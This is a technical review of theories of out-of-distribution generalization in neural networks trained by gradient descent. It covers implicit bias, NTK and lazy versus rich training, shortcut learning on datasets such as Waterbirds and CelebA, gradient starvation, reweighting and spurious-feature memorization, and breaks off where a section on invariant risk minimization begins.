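# Out-of-distribution generalization in SGD-trained neural networks, and what linear and kernel theories leave out

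## Why the training method matters when test data differ from training data

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them until the network's outputs match the labels in a set of examples. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly measures the error on a small random batch of examples and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Engineers then test the network on examples not used in training. Its performance on examples from the same distribution as the training data is called in-distribution (ID) performance, and it is often much better than out-of-distribution (OOD) performance, which is measured on examples from another distribution, such as data from a new hospital or a new camera.

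Most modern networks are overparameterized, meaning they have enough parameters to fit the training set exactly in many different ways. A function that fits it exactly is called an interpolator. Two interpolators agree on the training set but may disagree everywhere else, so it matters which one training finds. Inductive bias is whatever leads a learning method to one function rather than others that fit the training data equally well, and it includes the architecture, the initial weights and the optimizer. Implicit bias is the part that comes from the training algorithm without being written into the loss.

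Much of the theory of OOD failure replaces the SGD-trained network with a model that is easier to analyse, but that model is not guaranteed to reach the same interpolator as the network.

### What the training data leave open

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, use a definition of OOD risk that is common in this literature. Let $\mathbb{D}$ be the set of all distributions on which a model $h$ ought to work, only some of which supply training data. The OOD risk is the worst expected loss over that set:

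$$R_{\text{OOD}}(h)=\max_{D\in\mathbb{D}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\ell(h(x),y).$$

Because the definition takes the maximum over $\mathbb{D}$, a model cannot make up for failure on one distribution by succeeding on another. The definition is not useful until we specify which distributions $\mathbb{D}$ contains. If $\mathbb{D}$ contains every distribution, then for any model $h$ it includes one on which all of $h$'s answers are wrong, so no model can do well.

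Ordinary learning, without a distribution shift, has a milder form of the same problem. In *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning*, Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues (2023) recall the "no free lunch" theorem: for any learning rule and any number $m$ of training examples, there is a distribution that some function labels perfectly but on which the rule's expected error is at least $\frac12-\frac{m}{2|\mathcal X|}$, where $|\mathcal X|$ is the number of possible inputs. More data eventually help in that setting because the sample comes to cover the inputs. Under a distribution shift, more data may never help, as an example with two inputs shows.

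Suppose every training example satisfies $x_2=2x_1$ and $y=x_1$, so that the examples are points such as $(1,2)$ with label 1 and $(3,6)$ with label 3. A linear model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ fits all of them if and only if $w_1+2w_2=1$. The weights that satisfy this equation form a line, and more examples of the same kind would not rule any of them out. The test points $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$ break the pattern. They add up to $(1,2)$, so the predictions of any linear model that fits the training data must add up to 1, but the training data do not determine either prediction.

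| Function | Weights | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolator with the smallest L2 norm | (1/5, 2/5) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Interpolator with the smallest L1 norm | (0, 1/2) | 0 | 1 |
| Truth, if $x_1$ sets the label | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Truth, if $x_2$ sets the label | (0, 1/2) | 0 | 1 |

The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared weights, and the L1 norm is the sum of their absolute values. If $x_2$ sets the label, the minimum-L1 weights are exactly right and the minimum-L2 weights are off by 0.2 at both test points. If $x_1$ sets it, both do badly, with errors of 1 for minimum L1 and 0.8 for minimum L2. Neither norm is better in general. The L1 solution relies on $x_2$ only because $x_2$ is the larger number, so a smaller weight on it suffices. If $x_2$ were measured in units four times as large, so that $x_2=x_1/2$, the minimum-L1 weights would be $(1,0)$.

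### Three kinds of theory

Linear models are the oldest substitute for neural networks in theoretical work. They compute a weighted sum of features that the analyst fixes in advance. This makes everything about training computable, but the model never learns new features.

A second approach keeps the network but straightens it out. Write $f(\theta,x)$ for the output at input $x$ with weights $\theta$, and $\theta_0$ for the initial weights. For small changes of the weights,

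$$f(\theta,x)\approx f(\theta_0,x)+\langle\nabla_\theta f(\theta_0,x),\ \theta-\theta_0\rangle .$$

The right-hand side is still non-linear in $x$, but it is linear in the weights, with the gradient $\nabla_\theta f(\theta_0,x)$ serving as a long list of fixed features. Inner products of these gradients form the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced:

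$$K(x,x')=\sum_j g_j(x)\,g_j(x'),$$

where $g_j(x)$ is the entry of the gradient $\nabla_\theta f(\theta_0,x)$ that belongs to the $j$-th weight.

A kernel is a measure of similarity between inputs, and this one governs how training on some inputs changes the output at others. Under squared loss with $N$ training examples and very small steps, the output at any point $x$ moves at the rate

$$\partial_t f(x)=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N K(x,x_i)\,\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr).$$

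The formula also applies to test points far from the training data. Each training error changes the output at $x$ in proportion to the similarity $K(x,x_i)$. If $K$ stays constant during training, the architecture and the initialization determine those similarities before any label is used. Jacot and colleagues proved that $K$ stays constant for fully connected networks as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. Their proof assumes Gaussian initial weights, a particular scaling of each layer by its width, and a smooth activation function (the non-linear step inside each unit). The ReLU activation, which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, is not smooth at zero, so the theorem does not cover it, though they suspect that smoothness is not strictly necessary.

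The remaining approach, optimization-independent analysis, ignores the training procedure and studies all functions in a class, or all minimizers of an objective. In the two-input example, it establishes only that the weights lie on the line $w_1+2w_2=1$, where the output at $(1,0)$ can be any number. This result correctly describes what the data determine and is useful for proving that no method can succeed without further assumptions, but it does not predict well what a particular method will do.

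Zhang and colleagues say that most earlier theory of OOD failure studies either linear models and NTKs or arbitrary functions without an optimizer, and they argue that neither approach captures the inductive biases of neural networks. This seems too strong as a general claim about the NTK. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) compared networks of finite, practical size with their linearized versions and found excellent agreement in their predictions across several architectures, optimizers and losses. Some real networks therefore do behave like their linearized versions, and the dispute is over which ones.

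### Where gradient descent ends up in linear models

In linear regression with squared loss, gradient descent that starts from zero weights finds the interpolator with the smallest L2 norm. The gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the weights always remain one too. Only one interpolator has this form. Any other equals it plus a nonzero vector orthogonal to every training input, which increases the norm without changing the training predictions. In the example, all training inputs are multiples of $(1,2)$, so the weights move along that direction and stop at $(1/5,2/5)$.

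The result also holds for SGD, but it depends on starting at zero, a condition that Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) make explicit in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*. If gradient descent in the example starts at $(2,-1)$, which is at right angles to $(1,2)$, it ends at $(2.2,-0.6)$. This solution also fits every training example, and its output at $(1,0)$ is 2.2.

Classification works differently, because the usual logistic loss keeps falling as the scores grow and never reaches zero. If some linear rule separates the two classes (labels $y_i=\pm1$), gradient descent makes the weights larger without end. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that their direction nevertheless settles down, to the maximum-margin solution

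$$w^*=\arg\max_{\|w\|_2\le1}\ \min_i\ y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle .$$

Among classifiers of fixed L2 norm, the maximum-margin classifier is the one whose smallest score on the correct side is largest. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, maximum margin has the same role in separable classification as minimum norm has in regression. Unlike in regression, the initial weights do not affect the limit, but the shape of the loss does. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved convergence to the L2 maximum margin for a large family of losses whose tails shrink faster than any polynomial, including the logistic loss, and showed that it fails for heavier tails. Convergence is also very slow. Soudry and colleagues found that the direction improves only logarithmically in comparison with the loss,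 so a classifier trained for an ordinary length of time may still be some way from the maximum margin.

Architecture can change which function training selects even when it doesn't change which functions the network can represent. Gerbelot and colleagues give the example of networks without any non-linearity, which can represent only linear functions. With the logistic loss, a deep fully connected network still ends at the L2 maximum margin. A convolutional network (which slides the same weights across all positions of the input) with a single hidden layer instead favours a small L1 norm of the weights' Fourier transform, and so functions made of few frequencies. An analysis of the function class alone could not distinguish the two networks.

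*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, uses the maximum-margin result to explain generalization, because standard bounds guarantee a low error for classifiers with a large margin. These bounds apply only to new examples from the training distribution. If the distribution shifts, the theorem still identifies the function that training selects, but predicting how that function behaves on the new data requires a separate analysis.

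### Lazy and rich training

A network is in the lazy regime when its weights barely move during training and the NTK stays nearly constant. Training is then linear regression on the gradient features, so the regression result applies. Under squared loss, if training reaches zero error, the network ends at the interpolator closest to its initial function in the kernel norm. The kernel norm of a function is the smallest L2 norm of any weights on the gradient features that produce it. If the initial function is zero, the network ends at the interpolator with the smallest kernel norm.

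Early work attributed lazy training to network width. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) traced it instead to output scale, showing that essentially any parametric model trains lazily, whatever its width, if its output is multiplied by a large enough factor and its initial output is kept near zero. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) adds that infinitely wide networks need not be lazy, and that the non-lazy limits can perform better. In the non-lazy regime, called the rich regime, hidden units adapt to the task and the kernel changes with them. According to Lavie and colleagues, a wide network's regime depends on how its initialization scale, learning rate and width relate to one another. They judge that networks in practice often operate far from the lazy limit.

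The clearest view of the passage from one regime to the other comes from a toy. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own hidden units and the output is

$$f(x)=\sum_i \beta_i x_i,\qquad \beta_i=w_{+,i}^2-w_{-,i}^2 .$$

This is still a linear function of $x$. Only the parametrization is new. Start every $w$ at the same value $\alpha$, so that all $\beta_i$ begin at zero, and train on squared loss with infinitesimally small steps. If training reaches zero error, it ends at the interpolator that minimizes

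$$Q_\alpha(\beta)=\alpha^2\sum_i q\!\left(\frac{\beta_i}{\alpha^2}\right),\qquad q(z)=\int_0^z\operatorname{arcsinh}(u/2)\,du .$$

The function $q$ grows like $z^2$ for small $z$ and roughly like $|z|\log|z|$ for large $z$. A large $\alpha$ therefore gives the minimum-L2 solution, which is also the solution found by lazy training. As $\alpha$ shrinks to zero, the solution approaches the minimum-L1 solution.

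For the two-input example, the formula gives weights of about $(0.199,\,0.400)$ for $\alpha=1$, $(0.067,\,0.467)$ for $\alpha=0.1$ and $(0.007,\,0.496)$ for $\alpha=0.01$. The gradient for each $w$ contains $w$ as a factor, so small weights grow exponentially, and since $x_2$ is twice $x_1$, the weights on $x_2$ grow at twice the rate. If the weights start very small, those on $x_2$ grow enough to fit the training data while those on $x_1$ have hardly changed. If they start large, no weight has to grow by much relative to its initial value, so the growth does not compound.

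The same data, function class and loss thus give different answers at $(1,0)$, depending on one number the engineer sets before training. This fits poorly with the ranking by Gerbelot and colleagues, who place initialization, batch size and step size together as the least significant influence on inductive bias, below the architecture and the geometry of the search.

The task determines which end of the range is better. Woodworth and colleagues note that when the label depends on only $r$ of $d$ inputs, the L1 solution needs on the order of $r\log d$ examples to generalize well, while the L2 solution needs on the order of $d$. The L1 end can be hard to reach, however. Under their guarantee, a moderately large $\alpha$ is enough to come close to minimum L2, but coming close to minimum L1 takes an exponentially small $\alpha$. The two-input example is less demanding, because the unwanted weight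 shrinks roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. The way the initial weights are divided between the two layers also affects the solution. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) shows that an uneven division pushes a diagonal network towards the lazy solution even when the overall scale is very small.

### Infinitely wide networks that learn features

Diagonal networks remain linear in their inputs. The nearest equivalent for a non-linear network is due to Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*. They describe a network with one hidden layer of infinite width as a distribution over neurons. Let $\phi(\theta,x)$ be the contribution of a neuron with weights $\theta$, scaled to length 1, and let $\nu$ be a non-negative measure that records how much weight the network places on each such neuron. When gradient descent trains both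 layers on the logistic loss, the limit, once normalized, solves

$$\max_{\nu(\text{all neurons})\,\le\,1}\ \min_i\ y_i\int\phi(\theta,x_i)\,d\nu(\theta).$$

When both layers train, the limit is a maximum-margin classifier with a constraint on the total weight of its neurons. This constraint is L1-like, so the solution tends to use few kinds of neuron. When only the output layer trains, the limit is a maximum-margin classifier in a kernel norm, which spreads weight over all the random neurons present at the start. In two dimensions, training both layers gives decision boundaries made of straight pieces, while training only the output layer gives smooth curves.

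The theorem requires strong conditions. The initial neurons must point in every direction, the loss must have an exponential tail, and the activation must be smooth enough, which allows the squared ReLU but not the ReLU. Chizat and Bach have a separate theorem for ReLU networks, but it relies on an assumption they call arguably too strong. They also assume without proof that the normalized distribution of neurons converges, and they give no rate for this convergence.

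Their experiments suggest that this account holds despite some of these limitations. They trained ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units on data in which two coordinates formed a three-by-three grid of clusters, each assigned a random class, and the other coordinates were noise. In higher dimensions, training both layers gave a lower test error than training only the output layer. But the test data had the same distribution as the training data, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the noise coordinates shifted.

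In another run, with very large initial weights and small steps, the classifier first approached the maximum margin of the tangent kernel (the lazy regime) and later moved to the maximum margin over neurons (the rich regime). A single run can thus pass through both regimes, and when it stops then helps determine which function the network learns.

### Core, spurious and background features

In applied work, unlike in the two-input example, people can often say which input "really" sets the label, and the field has terms for the different kinds of feature. A core feature predicts the label in every distribution under consideration. A spurious feature, or shortcut, correlates with the label in training but not in every test distribution. A background feature is unrelated to the label, but its distribution may change at test time.

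Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds, a dataset that illustrates core and spurious features. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of either water (ocean or lake) or forest. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land; in the test set, each kind of bird is split evenly between the two. The bird's appearance is the core feature and the scene is the spurious one. (The picture's brightness would be a background feature in the technical sense if it varied independently of the species, but the scene is not.) Zhang and colleagues proved that SGD can build even such unrelated features into a ReLU network, an effect they named feature contamination. Trained networks also show a simplicity bias, meaning they tend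 to rely on the simplest predictive feature and neglect more complex ones, and a lake may well be simpler to recognize than a bird.

Two kinds of bird and two kinds of scene make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. If $\mathbb{D}$ consists of all mixtures of the four groups, the expected loss on each mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so the worst mixture is the worst group by itself. With the error rate as the loss, OOD risk is therefore one minus worst-group accuracy.

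The training set has 4,795 images, of which only 56 show waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues used SGD to fine-tune a pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on this set. It reached 100% training accuracy in every group, including waterbirds on land. Its average test accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training set, was 97.3%, but its worst-group test accuracy was 60.0%.

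They then trained on the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. The paper describes the results as similar, since a network that fits all the training data is already close to optimal for both objectives. On the face dataset CelebA, worst-group test accuracy was 41.1% under both. On Waterbirds, however, it rose from 60.0% to 76.9%, even though training accuracy was 100% in every group under either objective. Adding a strong L2 penalty on the weights, which kept the network from fitting all the training data, raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6% under the worst-group objective. Under the average loss, the same penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%, because the network then misclassified most of the worst group even in training.

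## Shortcuts and minority groups in linear and linearized classifiers

On Waterbirds, training with the worst-group objective and a strong L2 penalty raised worst-group accuracy and kept the network from fitting all its training data. A small model cannot fit all the data either, so shrinking the model might also help. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* by training models of many sizes. They used a reweighted loss, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training set so that every group counts equally.

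The CelebA experiments used ResNet-10 networks of different widths, trained to recognize blond hair, with gender as the shortcut. In the Waterbirds experiments, the images passed through a fixed, pretrained network and then a layer of random ReLU units, and only a linear classifier on top was trained.

| Data | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Narrowest network (width 1) | 12.4% | 25.6% |
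| CelebA | Networks wide enough to fit all the data | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random units | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Enough random units to fit all the data | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error improved with size on both datasets. Without reweighting, the worst group did badly at every size.

A simulation with 3,000 examples, 90% of them in majority groups (where the shortcut agrees with the label), showed the same pattern. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at about 55%. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the shortcut with noise, or made the groups equal in size, large models did best on the worst group too. Increasing model size raised worst-group error only when the majority was large and the shortcut was informative enough compared with the core feature.

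### Why a minimum-norm classifier memorizes the minority

To explain this, Sagawa and colleagues analysed a linear classifier. Let the label $y$ and the spurious attribute $a$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, with $a=y$ in the majority groups and $a=-y$ in the minority groups. Each input has three parts:

$$x_{\text{core}}\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma_{\text{core}}^2),\quad x_{\text{spu}}\sim\mathcal N(a,\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2),\quad x_{\text{noise}}\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\tfrac{s^2}{N}I_N\right).$$

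When $N$ is large, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly orthogonal, and each has a squared length of about $s^2$. A classifier can therefore memorize an example by adding a multiple of its noise vector to the weights, which changes that example's score and hardly any other.

The maximum-margin classifier is, up to scale, the smallest-norm $w$ for which every margin $y\langle w,x\rangle$ is at least 1. Raising one example's margin by $m$ requires adding $m/s^2$ times its noise vector to $w$, which increases the squared norm by $m^2/s^2$. We compare two ways of fitting the data, taking $\sigma_{\text{spu}}=0$ and $\sigma_{\text{core}}=1$ for simplicity.

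A weight of 1 on the shortcut gives every majority example a margin of 1 and every minority example a margin of $-1$. The classifier must then raise each of the $n_{\min}$ minority margins by 2. If it ignores the shortcut instead, it has to deal with the roughly 16% of all $n$ examples whose core value has the wrong sign. Each of these needs a rise of at least 1, however large the weight on the core feature. The squared norms are

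$$\|w_{\text{shortcut}}\|^2\approx 1+\frac{4\,n_{\min}}{s^2},\qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2\gtrsim\frac{0.16\,n}{s^2}.$$

With 1,000 examples, 20 of them in the minority, and $s^2=10$, using the shortcut requires a squared weight norm of 9, while using the core feature requires at least 16. In a large dataset, the shortcut requires a smaller norm whenever the minority makes up less than about 4% of the examples. The resulting classifier has no training errors, but memorization doesn't help with new minority examples, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

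The actual minimum-norm classifier may mix both features. The theorem of Sagawa and colleagues covers such mixtures and gives a worst-group error of at least 2/3 for large enough $N$. With no noise features, memorization is impossible, and the reweighted classifier's worst-group error stays below 1/4. However, the theorem assumes at least 2,000 majority examples per minority example, whereas Waterbirds has 19, so the evidence for realistic proportions comes from the experiments.

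### When the core feature suffices

In this model the core feature is noisy, so even the best possible predictor for the training distribution would partly rely on the shortcut. This describes Waterbirds poorly, because the bird alone determines the label there. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) therefore studies tasks in which the core feature predicts the label perfectly.

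In the simplest such task, the core feature equals $y$ and the shortcut equals $\pm B$, which gives four kinds of example. The margin conditions are $w_{\text{core}}+Bw_{\text{spu}}\ge1$ for the majority and $w_{\text{core}}-Bw_{\text{spu}}\ge1$ for the minority. Adding them gives $w_{\text{core}}\ge1$, so the smallest-norm solution is $(1,0)$. If the data include any minority examples, the maximum-margin classifier therefore ignores the shortcut, however strong the correlation, and this task alone does not explain why trained classifiers rely on it.

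One explanation is what Nagarajan and colleagues call a geometric skew. They computed random ReLU features of handwritten digits and found that the norm of the maximum-margin classifier grows with the number of examples, probably because larger samples contain harder ones. Let $r$ be the norm needed to classify only the minority from core features, divided by the norm needed to classify everyone from core features. If $r$ is small, it is cheaper to fit the majority with the shortcut and use the core features for the minority. For $B=1$ the theorem states, informally,

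$$1-2\sqrt r\ \le\ w_{\text{spu}}\ \le\ \frac1r-1.$$

As the minority shrinks, $r$ falls towards 0 and the shortcut's weight rises to about 1 or more, so flipping the shortcut can reverse the prediction. As the groups become equal, $r$ approaches 1 and the weight approaches 0. The lower bound is informative only for $r<1/4$, and Nagarajan and colleagues observe the growth of the norm but do not derive it. They apply the same argument informally to neural networks. When they added a line to CIFAR-10 photographs and matched its colour to the class only in training, a ResNet lost at least 10% of its accuracy at test time.

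A different route to the same failure needs no hard examples, only a shortcut with large values. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied inputs consisting of a shortcut $\pm B$, a core feature equal to $y$, and standard Gaussian noise, with $d$ dimensions in all. Using the core feature alone costs a squared norm of 1. A shortcut with large $B$ costs only about $1/B^2$, but it misclassifies the $k$ minority examples. Summing their noise vectors, each multiplied by its label, gives a direction that raises all their margins. Each gains in proportion to $d$, while the disturbance to the other examples grows only like $\sqrt d$. Ignoring that disturbance, the total cost is about

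$$\frac1{B^2}+\frac{4k}{d},$$

which is below 1 if $B$ is large and $d$ exceeds $4k$. Puli and colleagues proved that the maximum-margin classifier then depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature, provided that $k<n/10$, $d\ge C_1k\log(3n)$ and $B>C_2\sqrt{d/k}$ for some constants. These conditions allow $d<n$, so shortcut learning can occur even in a linear model with fewer parameters than examples.

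In Puli and colleagues' experiment, with $d=300$, $B=10$ and 1,000 training examples, the shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time in training and 10% at test time. The classifier reached 100% training accuracy but less than 40% test accuracy. They attribute the low test accuracy to margin maximization. But with about 100 minority examples, $4k/d$ is about 1.3, so by the rough estimate above, fitting the data with the core feature takes a smaller weight norm than using the shortcut. Since gradient descent approaches the maximum margin very slowly, the length of training may explain part of the result.

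### What happens before the limit

Nagarajan and colleagues call the effect of finite training time a statistical skew. It appears even in the four-point task, where the maximum margin ignores the shortcut. Suppose the majority has share $p$ of the data, $B=1$, and training follows the exponential loss $e^{-y\langle w,x\rangle}$ from zero weights in infinitesimal steps. Solving the equations of motion gives

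$$w_{\text{core}}=\tfrac12\ln\big[(1+2pt)(1+2(1-p)t)\big],\qquad w_{\text{spu}}=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+2pt}{1+2(1-p)t}.$$

The shortcut's weight increases monotonically towards $\frac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is about 1.1 for $p=0.9$. It becomes unimportant only because the core weight keeps growing like $\ln t$, so the ratio of shortcut weight to core weight shrinks like $1/\ln t$. For $p=0.9$ this ratio is 0.17 at $t=1{,}000$ and 0.08 at $t=1{,}000{,}000$. Nagarajan and colleagues proved the same rate for every task in their class that has no geometric skew, with slower convergence for stronger correlations.

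In the four-point task, this leftover weight does little harm by itself. At $t=1{,}000$ the classifier still gets every minority example right, and a reversed shortcut would need to be about six times as large as in training to change the prediction. The leftover weight does more harm when combined with other weaknesses.

To test the effect on neural networks, they built a dataset containing every image twice, once with each alignment of the shortcut. They then duplicated the majority copies until they outnumbered the minority copies ten to one. Duplicates leave the maximum-margin classifier unchanged because they repeat conditions it already meets. But a fully connected network on digits and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 both became less robust to changes in the shortcut's correlation and size.

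### Gradient starvation

Logistic loss also creates competition between features. Write $m_i=y_if(x_i)$ for the margin of example $i$. For any model $f$ with weights $\theta$, gradient descent moves the weights in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta L=\sum_i\frac{1}{1+e^{m_i}}\;y_i\nabla_\theta f(x_i).$$

With logistic loss, an example's gradient is scaled by a factor that falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to about 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once an easily learned feature has given an example a large margin, that example therefore contributes almost nothing to learning any other feature. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) formalized this effect, which earlier work had already named.

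Their theory replaces the network by its linear expansion around the initial weights, as in the NTK regime. They multiply each training example's gradient features by its label and take the singular value decomposition of the resulting matrix. Each right singular vector counts as a feature, and its singular value $s_j$ as the feature's strength. If $z_j^*$ is the trained model's total response to feature $j$, then feature $i$ starves feature $j$ when

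$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0.$$

Using an approximation for small weight decay and features that overlap only weakly in the training examples, they showed that the stronger of two features reduces how much the model learns of the weaker one. Under squared loss with a fixed kernel, by contrast, the model learns each feature independently. These features are mathematical directions and need not correspond to objects such as a bird or a lake.

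As a remedy, they proposed spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's squared outputs. On CelebA, a variant of it raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The gain depends heavily on the baseline. Puli and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay of ordinary training and obtained a worst-group accuracy of 72.8%, compared with 81.4% for the penalty. When they chose settings without using group labels, ordinary training reached 57.5% and the penalty 70.3%.

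Puli and colleagues also explain differently why penalizing large outputs helps. They argue that the penalty pushes the margins of all examples towards equality. In their linear task, which has fewer parameters than examples, only one classifier gives every example the same margin, and it uses only the core feature. They showed that a key assumption of the starvation analysis fails in this task even though the penalty still works, so equal margins seem the better explanation there. But their proof does not extend to overparameterized models, in which many classifiers can have equal margins.

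A network trained with the penalty can still learn the shortcut. In an experiment on coloured digits, Pezeshki and colleagues reversed the relation between colour and label at test time. Accuracy was 23.7% after ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty, although they tuned the settings on the test environment. When they removed the digits and kept the reversed colours, both networks scored 9.4%. Both had learned to use colour, but the penalized network made less confident predictions from it and had learned more from the shapes.

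### Why reweighting may change nothing

In some settings, giving minority examples more weight to stop a model from neglecting them has no effect on the final model. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, both for fixed weights and for weights that change during training, as in worst-group training. (ERM, empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training on the average loss.)

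For a linear model with squared loss, the argument extends the one for minimum-norm solutions. Weighting an example changes the size of its contribution to each step but not its direction, so training from the same starting point still ends at the same interpolator. The theorem assumes that the inputs are linearly independent and that training error goes to zero. Small steps guarantee zero training error in the limit if the example weights converge to positive values.

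Zhai and colleagues extended this to very wide, fully connected networks with smooth activations. As width grows, the outputs of the reweighted and ordinary networks converge to each other at every test point in the unit ball, including points far from the training data. The proof requires the output-layer weights to start at zero. They added this condition because they found a flaw in the proofs by Lee and colleagues that their own proof builds on. The flaw does not affect the agreement Lee and colleagues measured in experiments.

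Linear models trained with logistic loss approach the maximum-margin classifier with or without reweighting. This result does not extend to wide networks without regularization, because their weights grow without limit and leave the region where the linear approximation holds. An L2 penalty keeps the weights finite, and a wide network that still achieves a low training loss then agrees with the maximum-margin linearized classifier wherever that classifier's score is large enough.

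A penalty can make the example weights matter only if it is strong enough to worsen the fit noticeably, because under squared loss, a regularized wide network that reaches a training loss below $\epsilon$ has outputs that differ from those of ordinary training by at most order $\sqrt\epsilon$. This agrees with the earlier Waterbirds result, in which worst-group training did best with a penalty that prevented a perfect fit.

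The unpenalized results fit the theory less consistently. Worst-group and average training gave the same worst-group accuracy on CelebA, as the theory would suggest, but worst-group training did clearly better on Waterbirds, although both methods fitted every training example. The theorem did not apply to those networks because they trained for a finite time and could change their features. The duplicated-image experiment also shows that weights can matter before the limit, since duplicating an example ten times is equivalent to weighting it by ten.

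Removing majority examples, unlike giving them less weight, removes constraints on the maximum-margin classifier. Sagawa and colleagues cut every CelebA group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, against 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with reweighting. Average error was almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. When the groups are equal in size, the shortcut gives the wrong label for half of the examples, so relying on it no longer reduces memorization much.

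Changing the loss can also help. Zhai and colleagues point to losses with polynomial tails, for which the limit of a linear classifier does depend on the example weights. Their theorem does not cover invariance penalties, which add a term to the loss instead of weighting examples.

### Memorized backgrounds

A model can associate a pattern with a label even when the two are unrelated. In *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, Bombari and Mondelli (2023) analysed inputs made of a core part and an independent background, such as a digit with a border of random noise. After training, they removed or replaced the core part and checked whether the output still carried information about the original label. If it does, the model may give a new object on a familiar background the old object's label.

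They studied regression on fixed features $\varphi(x)$, either random features or the gradient features of the NTK. Consider two models, one trained on all the data and one trained without the example $z_1$. Both fit the remaining examples, so their weights differ only along $P^\perp\varphi(z_1)$, the part of $\varphi(z_1)$ that the other examples' features cannot reproduce. The change in output at a query $z$, divided by the change at $z_1$ itself, is therefore

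$$\mathcal F(z,z_1)=\frac{\varphi(z)^\top P^\perp\varphi(z_1)}{\|P^\perp\varphi(z_1)\|^2}.$$

Bombari and Mondelli call this ratio the feature alignment. They proved that when the query keeps only the background of $z_1$, the ratio is close to a positive constant $\gamma$ in large, overparameterized models. The covariance between the output and the memorized label is then at most $\gamma\sqrt{R\,\mathrm{Var}(y)}$, where $R$ is the mean squared test error of the model trained without $z_1$, so better generalization limits memorization.

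For the NTK of a two-layer network, $\gamma$ depends on the activation function and on the fraction $\alpha$ of the input that the background occupies. If the derivative of the activation is a constant plus a linear term, $\gamma=\alpha^2$. If a seventh-degree Hermite polynomial replaces the linear term, $\gamma=\alpha^8$. When the background occupies half the input, these values are 1/4 and 1/256. In experiments on digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, models with higher-degree activations did memorize less. More training data raised test accuracy and reduced memorization, and the same relation held in fully connected, convolutional and ResNet networks.

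Their proofs assume that the background carries no information about the label. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) studies informative backgrounds, first in regularized linear regression and then in overparameterized non-linear models. It proves a trade-off between reliance on the background and test loss, so some reliance can improve in-distribution performance.

### Which conclusions need fixed features

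All of these theorems assume that the features are fixed before training. The analyst supplies them in the linear models, and the initial weights determine them in the random-feature and NTK models.

The reweighting equivalence depends on this assumption most directly. If the gradient features change during training, the steps no longer stay in a space fixed in advance. The example weights can then influence which features the network learns, and two networks that fit the same data may end at different interpolators.

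The norm comparisons also depend on fixed feature scales, which determine how much norm is needed to use the core feature, use the shortcut or memorize an example. A network that learns features can change these amounts by strengthening its response to any of these inputs. Sagawa and colleagues trained every layer of their CelebA networks, so the harm from larger models also occurs when features can change, but their linear proof does not establish the cause in that case. Bombari and Mondelli's formula for $\gamma$ holds only for fixed features, although they also found the link between memorization and test error in experiments with ordinary networks.

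Gradient starvation depends only partly on linearization. The factor $1/(1+e^{m_i})$ comes from the logistic loss and shrinks an example's gradient as its margin $m_i$ grows, in any network trained on that loss. Pezeshki and colleagues use linearization to define the features and to prove that a stronger feature starves a weaker one. A proof for data with both a linear shortcut and an XOR rule shows that shortcut learning does not require a linearized network.

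## Invariant risk minimization when the network fits every training example

Reweighting can leave the final model unchanged. A penalty that compares several sources of data looks more promising because it adds a requirement besides low training error. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed the best-known method of this kind, IRM, in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019).

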